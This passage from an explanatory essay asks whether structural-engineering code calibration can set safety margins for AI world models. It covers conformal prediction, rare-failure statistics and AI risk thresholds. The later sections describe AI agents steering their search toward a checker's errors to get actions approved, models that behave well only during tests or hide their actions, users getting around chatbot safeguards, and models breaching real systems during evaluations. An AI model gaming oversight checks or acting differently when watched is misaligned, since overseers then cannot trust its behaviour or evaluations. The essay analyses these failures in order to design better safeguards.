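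Engineers often try several radii and keep the one that performs best on held-out data, as *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) reports. This can work well, but the target probability then does not determine the margin.

### Two meanings of calibration

Conformal prediction uses a "calibration set" of past errors, but calibrating a building code means something different. In statistics, calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so predictions given a 10 percent chance of missing do miss about 10 percent of the time. Code calibration only matches designs to a notional failure probability, so a code can meet its target exactly and still be statistically miscalibrated.

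A margin that meets its target failure rate on average can still be dangerous in particular conditions. Suppose a drone flies in calm air 90 percent of the time and in strong wind the rest. A margin that always holds in calm air and never in wind would meet a 10 percent target. Engineers can set separate margins for calm and windy days, but each margin needs its own data, and they have to know that wind matters.

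The guarantee also applies only to the quantity whose errors the engineers measured. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier method for forecasting human movement that set its margin in a model's latent space. The margin was meant to cover 95 percent of cases but covered only 79.3 percent of actual body positions. The 95 percent guarantee didn't apply to collisions because they happen in physical space.

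### How many trials a small probability takes

Suppose a system goes through n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table gives the exact results for several targets, and its last column gives the minimum number of cases needed for a conformal margin.

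| Target failure probability | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Minimum for a conformal margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 9 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 99 |
| 0.00135 (β = 3.0) | 2,200 | 3,500 | 740 |
| 0.000072 (β = 3.8) | 41,000 | 66,000 | 14,000 |
| 0.0000013 (β = 4.7) | 2.3 million | 3.6 million | 770,000 |

A conformal margin needs fewer cases because its guarantee holds only on average. With 740 cases, the margin for a β of 3.0 is the largest error observed. Later errors have a 37 percent chance of exceeding that margin more often than the target allows.

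The trials must be independent and resemble real use. For example, the 2.3 million time steps that a robot records in one afternoon do not count as 2.3 million independent trials.

Thumm and colleagues worked towards a target this small for robots that share a workspace with people, which are commonly limited to one dangerous failure per million hours. They calculated an upper bound of 0.95 failures per million hours, with 99.999 percent confidence. Demonstrating that through failure-free operation alone would take about 12 million hours, or nearly 1,400 years for one robot, so they estimated the hourly rate from limited recordings of human motion.

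Thumm and colleagues' result assumes that a person is in the robot's workspace for 2.3 minutes of every hour. If the risk is proportional to that time, someone who worked there continuously would face 26 times the hourly risk, well above the limit. They describe the bound as necessary but not sufficient for certification. The data still allowed much smaller margins, with predicted regions less than a seventh the volume of those based on the standard worst-case assumptions about human speed.

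### When a system changes the data it meets

A new margin can change how a system behaves, which can change the errors the margin has to cover. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated this with a car and a pedestrian. In the car's model, the pedestrian walked straight on, but the simulated pedestrian moved away when the car came close.

If the car starts with a large margin, it stays far from the pedestrian, who barely deviates from the prediction. The recorded errors are small, so the engineers reduce the margin. The car then drives closer and the pedestrian swerves, so the new errors exceed the new margin and are no longer exchangeable with the old ones.

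In the simulation, the margin was meant to contain at least 90 percent of the pedestrian's paths. When the researchers reset the margin after each round using the latest 1,000 runs, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the margin settled. Margins based on fixed data also had almost no coverage.

The researchers' solution is to limit how quickly the margin shrinks. If the current margin is r and the latest data support a smaller margin q, the next margin is

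(q + κr)/(1 + κ)

where κ bounds how much the other agents' behaviour changes when the margin changes. In a second simulation, with drones, κ was 0.6, the first margin was 8 metres and the data supported 1.31 metres. The rule reduced the margin to 3.82 metres in the first step and to about 1 metre after five.

This rule maintained at least 90 percent coverage in both simulations. In the pedestrian simulation, the margin settled at about 0.78, compared with 0.54 for the fixed-data methods, so the car followed a less efficient path. The guarantee requires a safe starting margin and a valid limit on how strongly others react. The proof that the margin converges also requires κ to be below 1/3, so it doesn't cover the drone simulation, although the margin settled there too.

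Losing coverage doesn't always cause collisions. All the methods avoided collisions in the drone simulation, including those without a valid guarantee, because the other drones had learned to keep clear.

Adaptive conformal methods adjust the margin while the system runs. In a simple version with a 10 percent target, each miss widens the margin by 9 millimetres and each success narrows it by 1 millimetre. If the margin stays within fixed limits, these changes must roughly balance over time, so the long-run miss rate approaches 10 percent even if conditions change.

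Engineers have applied this idea to navigation in crowds and to world models. *CoCoNav* (2026) adapts a robot's margins as it moves among pedestrians and bounds the long-run miss rate. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares the latent state that a world model predicted with the one inferred from the next observation. Its filter uses these errors to set a range of plausible states, then evaluates safety at the worst state in the range. The filter therefore becomes more conservative when the model's predictions get worse.

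A long-run guarantee doesn't limit when the misses happen. A delivery robot could miss on every trip during one snowy month and still meet its annual target. The method also corrects for misses only after they occur, so it suits prediction errors that are frequent and usually harmless. It can't keep the probability of a catastrophe below 1 in a million, because a catastrophe would have to occur before the method could adjust.

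### Promised and observed failure rates

In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) tested a method like the one in the drone example on a simulated quadrotor whose planner used a neural network trained without the random disturbances of the real task. They set the margin using 100 planning problems, enlarged the obstacles and shrank the goal by that margin, then tested the planner on 100 new problems.

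Without a margin, about 45 percent of the plans failed. With a margin set to allow a failure rate of up to 70 percent, about 20 percent failed, and with one set to allow up to 10 percent, none did. The method is conservative partly because each calibration error was the largest from ten different flights, and partly because a quadrotor can leave its predicted path by more than the margin without hitting anything.

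The planner found fewer plans as the margin grew, though it still solved most problems. The failure rates count only the problems for which it found a plan. With no failures in at most 100 plans, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 percent, so the experiment can't show whether the method would reach a β of 3.0.

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, trained controllers to earn rewards and to have a high verified probability of staying safe. They used 1,000 simulated runs to set the margins and another 2,000 to verify safety. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, they gave useful guarantees for at least 50 time steps, while none of the five comparison methods had useful guarantees beyond 20.

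Even if all 2,000 runs pass, the verified probability of safety is only 83 percent. The formula subtracts 0.03 from the pass rate to allow for sampling error, then multiplies the result by 0.90 and 0.95. The theorem also assumes that the margin is valid for every starting state, whereas ordinary conformal prediction guarantees validity only on average over starting states. The controllers rarely violated the safety limits in tests much longer than the verified period, so the actual violation rates were probably well below the guaranteed maximum.

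Other methods earned more reward in some tasks but had very poor safety. In the drone tasks, two of the other methods matched the verified safety of Ma and colleagues' controllers over long periods, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost still, which earned very little reward.

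## Whether code calibration carries over to AI world models

Statistical methods can set a world model's margin from data, but a target of 1 in a million takes about a million cases. Code calibration might offer a way around this. Structural engineers use targets such as 1 in 14,000 without having observed enough similar buildings to check them, because they copy the reliability of accepted designs and compare new designs with old ones. Builders of world models could set pessimism the same way if six things that are roughly true of beams were also true of AI systems:

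1. People already accept some systems, so a committee can read a target from them.
2. Similar cases recur, so one short list of factors can serve many of them.
3. The models are good enough to compare designs, even if the calculated probabilities are wrong.
4. The load does not respond to the margin.
5. Other safeguards keep gross errors rare.
6. Failures are visible and survivable, so engineers can revise the factors.

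How far these hold for AI depends mostly on how narrow the system's job is.

### Accepted systems to copy

The National Bureau of Standards took its 1980 targets from types of beams and columns that engineers had used for decades. AI agents have no such record, because a developer may replace a model within months, before rare failures have had time to occur. People who tolerate a chatbot's mistakes also have not agreed to let it manage their savings.

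But many AI systems take over a job that people or ordinary software already do, and the old arrangement can serve as the reference. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a European transport rule of this kind, which requires a new system to add no more risk than the existing state of the art.

AI developers make a similar comparison when they report marginal risk, the difference between a model's risk and some baseline. But the baseline might be human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. If it is always the latest model, risk can rise unnoticed. If each of ten successive models is 10 percent riskier than the one before, the tenth is about 2.6 times as risky as the starting point. A baseline with a fixed date, like the designs of the late 1970s that the bureau's team measured, prevents this.

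A system that does something new has no predecessor to copy. Nuclear engineers had much the same problem in 1980 and proposed starting from a limit on the whole plant's risk. Some AI researchers also want to start from a risk limit.

### Numerical limits on AI risk

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants AI companies to prove that they can reduce the annual risk of losing control of their systems to 1 in 100 million. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), he says this is in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. The article *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) quotes him arguing that if society accepts a 1 in 10 million chance of a meltdown each year, the limit for human extinction should be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion.

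Some nuclear limits are much less strict than that. Ziosi and colleagues report that Britain's nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Extinction is far worse than a meltdown, so a much lower limit makes sense, but Russell used his own judgment to decide how much lower.

Russell's limit also applies to one year, whereas most public estimates of AI catastrophe don't specify a period. The article lists a 10 percent estimate from Google's chief executive. If all of that risk fell in a single year, it would be 10 million times the limit. Spread over 50 years, it would be about 0.2 percent a year, or 200,000 times the limit. Nobody could confirm by observation that a company had met the limit, because by the rule of three, that would take 300 million years without a loss of control.

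Laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This definition sets no limit on how probable such an event may be.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to supply the missing part for cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they calculate

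expected annual harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from a success. They do this with and without AI, and add up the differences. In their illustration, cybercrime costs $500 billion a year without AI. To keep the extra harm from a highly capable model below $1 billion a year, its developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5 percent of what public access would bring. Public access would therefore add about $67 billion a year.

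The result is very uncertain. The $500 billion could plausibly be anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which alone would change the 1.5 percent to anywhere from 7.5 to 0.75 percent. Most of the other inputs are illustrative guesses, as Anterola and colleagues say. They also compare a yearly total with a legal figure that applies to a single incident. For biological weapons, they judged the evidence too limited to support any number.

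AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber risk includes automating an attack from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale" but gives no figure, and Anthropic's framework of February 2026 has no cyber threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another framework, whose thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Thresholds for biological risk often refer to "meaningful uplift", which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes as too vague to enforce consistently.

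Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies must define measurable risk tiers in advance, which stops them from relaxing the criteria just before a release. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the tiers are based on capabilities and that each company decides how much risk is acceptable. In aviation, the regulator sets that limit. Risk estimates under the code can be probabilities or just words such as "moderate".

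The code also requires a safety margin to cover uncertainty in the assessment, later improvements in the model, and possible safeguard failures. According to Ziosi and colleagues, companies often leave this margin out. Since the code sets no target probability, a company that includes a margin must choose its size by judgment, as engineers did under allowable stress design.

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with quantitative guarantees. Society could then set a curve that limits how often harmful events of each size may happen in a year, but Dalrymple and colleagues do not propose values for it. Other industries offer several models for such a curve, but *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that no single method fits every industry. The US Food and Drug Administration,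 for example, considers how likely a medical device is to malfunction, how likely a malfunction is to hurt the patient, and how many patients will use the device.

### Recurring cases and comparable errors

The bureau's team could describe most floor beams by a ratio of live load to dead load between 0.25 and 5, but no comparable range describes the work of an agent that writes software, books travel and negotiates contracts.

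An AI agent's builder could group its actions by what they affect, such as reading files, sending messages and moving money, and set a separate amount of pessimism for each group. This resembles having one safety factor for each type of load. But the danger often comes from a combination of actions. Reading a customer's file and sending a message are each harmless alone, but together they can leak private data. The 1980 building factors needed six load combinations, while an agent with 50 kinds of action has 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible sets of three. The builder can rule out most of these by restricting the agent's permissions, but this makes the agent less general.

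Using the world model only for comparisons does not cancel its errors unless they affect both sides equally. Dalrymple and colleagues note that many machine learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations. Suppose a world model understates the probability of harm by a factor of 10 for familiar plans and 1,000 for unfamiliar ones. If it rates a familiar plan and an unfamiliar one at 1 in a million each, their real risks are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Retraining the model can also change its errors, so safety factors calibrated for the old version may not suit the new one.

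Comparisons between systems are more reliable if builders keep the model fixed and test every system on the same recorded cases. Code committees do something similar when they prescribe standard distributions for loads. However, results from recorded cases apply only to similar situations.

The model must also be independent of the system it evaluates. Wang and colleagues warn that if the part that predicts outcomes and the part that chooses actions share data or internal representations, both can fail together. If both have lost track of an obstacle, the planner will choose a path through it and the check won't flag the collision.

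### An agent that searches for the model's errors

An AI agent chooses the actions that the world model has to evaluate, and it may choose them in response to the check, whereas building a stronger tower does not make the wind stronger.

In the mildest case, the agent simply makes many proposals. Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 on some scale of risk, and the builder adds a margin of m. A dangerous action passes if the model understates its risk by more than m, which has probability p. If the agent proposes n dangerous actions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

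1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows the margin that keeps this chance at 1 in 10,000. The last column assumes a heavier tail, in which the chance of an error above m is e^(−m).

| Dangerous actions proposed | Margin with normal errors | Margin with the heavier tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 16.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.4 | 23.0 |

A million blind attempts therefore require a margin 1.7 times as large if the errors are normal and 2.5 times as large if they have the heavier tail. A builder can provide either margin if someone counts the attempts and knows which distribution the errors follow.

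Directed search is much harder to allow for. An agent that learns from each rejection, or that has a copy of the world model, can steer its search toward the largest error. The margin then has to exceed the worst error the agent can reach, however rare it is, so the margin can't be calibrated to a target failure probability.

People already search AI safeguards for weaknesses in this way. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its precautions within a day.

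Extra pessimism can increase the harm. Suppose 99 percent of an agent's proposals are safe, and the check accepts half of these. The other 1 percent are dangerous, and the check wrongly accepts 1 in 100 of them. About 1 in 5,000 accepted actions is then dangerous. Now suppose the builder makes the model more pessimistic, so the check accepts only a tenth of the safe proposals and 1 in 200 of the dangerous ones. About 1 in 2,000 accepted actions is then dangerous. If the agent keeps proposing actions until one passes, each action it takes is about 2.5 times as likely to cause harm as before.

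A builder can prevent some of this. Handing control to a simple backup after a rejection, instead of letting the agent try again, would remove the effect in the last example. The builder can also hide the check's reasons from the agent, avoid rewarding it for passing, and measure the model's errors on actions the agent selected. The method Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues used for cars and pedestrians also allows for reactions to the margin, but it requires a limit on how large those reactions can be, and nobody has one for an agent that might discover a new strategy.

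Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that the most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that carry out complicated plans reliably, which is possible only if the world can be predicted accurately. A verifier could then use an equally accurate model. This is a good argument that such models can exist, but the agent may still have one before the verifier does.

### Mistakes that no margin covers

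Target failure probabilities for structures assume that supervision and checking keep gross errors rare, but such errors also occur in AI development. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached real organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations. If a world model had checked the models' actions, and its builders had made the same mistake and represented those systems as part of the test, it would have rated the attacks harmless, however pessimistic its other assumptions were.

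As in construction, the remedy is independent checking. A second team could confirm that a test network has no route to the internet, and a firewall could block the route even if both teams are wrong. Software has an advantage because engineers can test a safeguard thousands of times before relying on it. But unlike a bad weld, which weakens one building, a mistake in a configuration file can affect every copy of an agent at once.

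Under the European code of practice, the safety margin should allow for people circumventing or switching off safeguards. Structural engineers avoid using safety factors for this. A switched-off safeguard gives no protection, and a margin large enough to compensate would probably block most useful actions.

### Learning from failures

Engineers corrected their loads and rules after Ferrybridge and the Elbe floods because the damage was obvious and society survived it. An AI failure might be neither obvious nor survivable. A system could leak data for months without anyone noticing. It could also recognise tests and behave well only during them, so a clean test record would be weak evidence of how it will behave in use. After a loss of control on the scale that Russell fears, there might be nobody able to revise the safety factors.

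Smaller failures can still provide evidence, as near-collapses of oil platforms did for offshore engineers. Public databases already collect AI incidents, though Ziosi and colleagues note that reporting to them is voluntary. Minor failures are evidence about major ones only if both have the same cause. A brief overload and a transformer fire both come from too much current, but a chatbot's wrong answers may be unrelated to whether a later agent would hide its actions.

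AI also changes much faster than building technology. Anterola and colleagues list results from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. No model released up to February 2026 completed it. Of two models released that April, one completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and the other in 6. Safety factors based on the February results would have been out of date within two months, while the American load factors of 1980 changed only slightly in two decades.

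### An illustration: charging cars in one neighbourhood

In a narrow setting, a builder can carry out every step of code calibration. The following example uses invented numbers throughout.

An AI controller decides when electric cars charge in a neighbourhood whose transformer can carry 500 kilowatts. Its world model forecasts peak evening demand from households and cars. If demand exceeds 500 kilowatts, a switch disconnects the chargers for a few minutes. The safety specification is therefore a single inequality. Dalrymple and colleagues describe writing such specifications for automated controllers as routine.

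The reference designs are neighbourhoods where the utility already uses a simple program. The program multiplies forecast demand by 1.25 and keeps the result below 500 kilowatts, which limits planned demand to 400 kilowatts. Customers accept the occasional interruption.

To find the reliability this implies, the utility compares old forecasts with meter readings. The forecasts are right on average, and their errors have a standard deviation of 12 percent for households and 4 percent for cars. When households make up 80 percent of the planned demand, their share is 320 kilowatts and the cars' share is 80. If the errors are normal and independent, the standard deviation of the total is √(38.4² + 3.2²) = 38.5 kilowatts, so β is 100/38.5 = 2.6.

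The household share is 80 percent on six evenings in ten, 60 percent on three in ten, and 40 percent on one in ten. Weighted by these frequencies, the average β is 3.0, which becomes the target. This target allows one interruption in 740 evenings, or about one every two years.

The utility then looks for separate factors on household and car demand that bring all three cases close to the target. It minimises the weighted squared error, as the bureau's team did, and rounds to the nearest 0.05, which gives 1.35 for households and 1.05 for cars.

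| Household share of demand | β with one factor of 1.25 | β with factors of 1.35 and 1.05 | Planned demand allowed by the new factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.6 | 3.0 | 388 kW |
| 60% | 3.4 | 3.1 | 407 kW |
| 40% | 4.7 | 3.2 | 427 kW |

The chance of an interruption ranged from 1 in 210 to 1 in 630,000 with the single factor, and ranges from 1 in 770 to 1 in 1,300 with two. The world model's predictions are now conservative mainly for households, which are harder to predict, and the controller can schedule more charging than before on evenings with many cars.

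If 1,000 neighbourhoods use these factors and always plan up to the limit, the utility should see about 410 interruptions a year. If it counts 900, it can remeasure the forecast errors and recompute the factors. It would also have to check when the interruptions happened, because a cold evening raises demand everywhere and most of the 900 might come from one or two nights. The substation that supplies all the neighbourhoods therefore needs its own target.

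Even this controller can select for errors in its model without being designed to. Suppose it can charge the cars in any of ten time slots, actual household demand is the same in all of them, and it picks the slot with the lowest forecast. That is also the slot where the forecast is most likely to be too low. If the errors are independent, the chance of an interruption rises from 1 in 770 to about 1 in 77. The utility can correct for this by calculating the factors from errors in the slots the controller chose, and must recalculate them whenever the controller changes.

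### The same steps for a general-purpose agent

The next table compares this controller with an agent that can read a company's email, write code and make payments.

| Step | Charging controller | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reference designs | Neighbourhoods with the old program | Human staff for some tasks, nothing for others |
| Implied reliability | Interruptions per evening | No agreed list of harms to count |
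| Target | Average of existing practice | A limit from law or policy |
| Margin | Measured forecast errors | Errors that depend on how the agent searches |
| Weights | Meter data | Partial data on use, with changing tasks |
| Revision | Hundreds of minor failures a year | Few comparable incidents before the next model |

Two steps of code calibration lack a necessary input when applied to AI world models. Calculating the implied reliability requires a definition of failure, and Dalrymple and colleagues explain how hard it is to define failure even for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Setting the margin requires a distribution of errors, which an agent's search can make meaningless.

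The other steps have weak inputs. Human staff are an imperfect reference because different people tend to make different mistakes, while a million copies of one agent can all make the same one. For the weights, Anthropic and OpenAI have published general statistics on how people use their models, but Ziosi and colleagues describe disclosure overall as limited.

An external target is hard to apply to single actions. If a million agents each take 100,000 actions a year that could lead to a loss of control, dividing Russell's limit equally among those actions allows each a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of causing one. No test could distinguish that probability from 1 in a billion.

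Narrower permissions would make the agent more like the charging controller. If the agent can pay only approved suppliers, up to a monthly limit, the company can count its wrong payments, compare them with those of human staff and calculate a margin. The company would have to treat the agent's email and code separately.

### An explicit target or false precision

A stated target is useful in practice even if nobody believes the probability behind it. It separates the risk that society tolerates from the pessimism added to allow for a poor model, so an outsider can see which one a developer has changed. It also makes different systems easier to compare. Anterola and colleagues argue that without common thresholds, a company can claim the same commitments as its rivals while using a weaker trigger, which pressures the rivals to weaken theirs. Building codes became more consistent when their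 writers adopted a common β, even though the probabilities attached to it were notional.

The argument against giving a number is that people will take it literally. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when used to compare very different risks. Estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe already vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports 99.99 percent from the researcher Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun, another AI researcher, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some estimates refer to human extinction, and others to the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. A developer under pressure to report a low number could find an expert or a model to support it.

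The danger of false precision depends on where the target came from. As with buildings, an error that affects every estimate equally cancels out if the builder took the target from estimates for an accepted system, but not if the target is a limit set independently of such estimates. The charging controller can use a target taken from an accepted system. A general-purpose agent has no accepted predecessor for much of what it does, so it would need an independent limit, and nobody knows how to calculate a true failure probability to compare with that limit.

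Capability thresholds avoid this problem because they don't require a probability of harm. Anterola and colleagues propose one for cyber risk that requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete the 32-step attack at all. They chose this over a specific success rate because any such rate would be harder to defend. The trigger also requires the lower confidence limit on the success rate to be above zero, which is meant to keep a single lucky run from setting it off. But with their method of calculating the limit, one success always puts it above zero, so a single lucky run can still set off the trigger. And a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a success rate as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence, or might succeed with more computing power.
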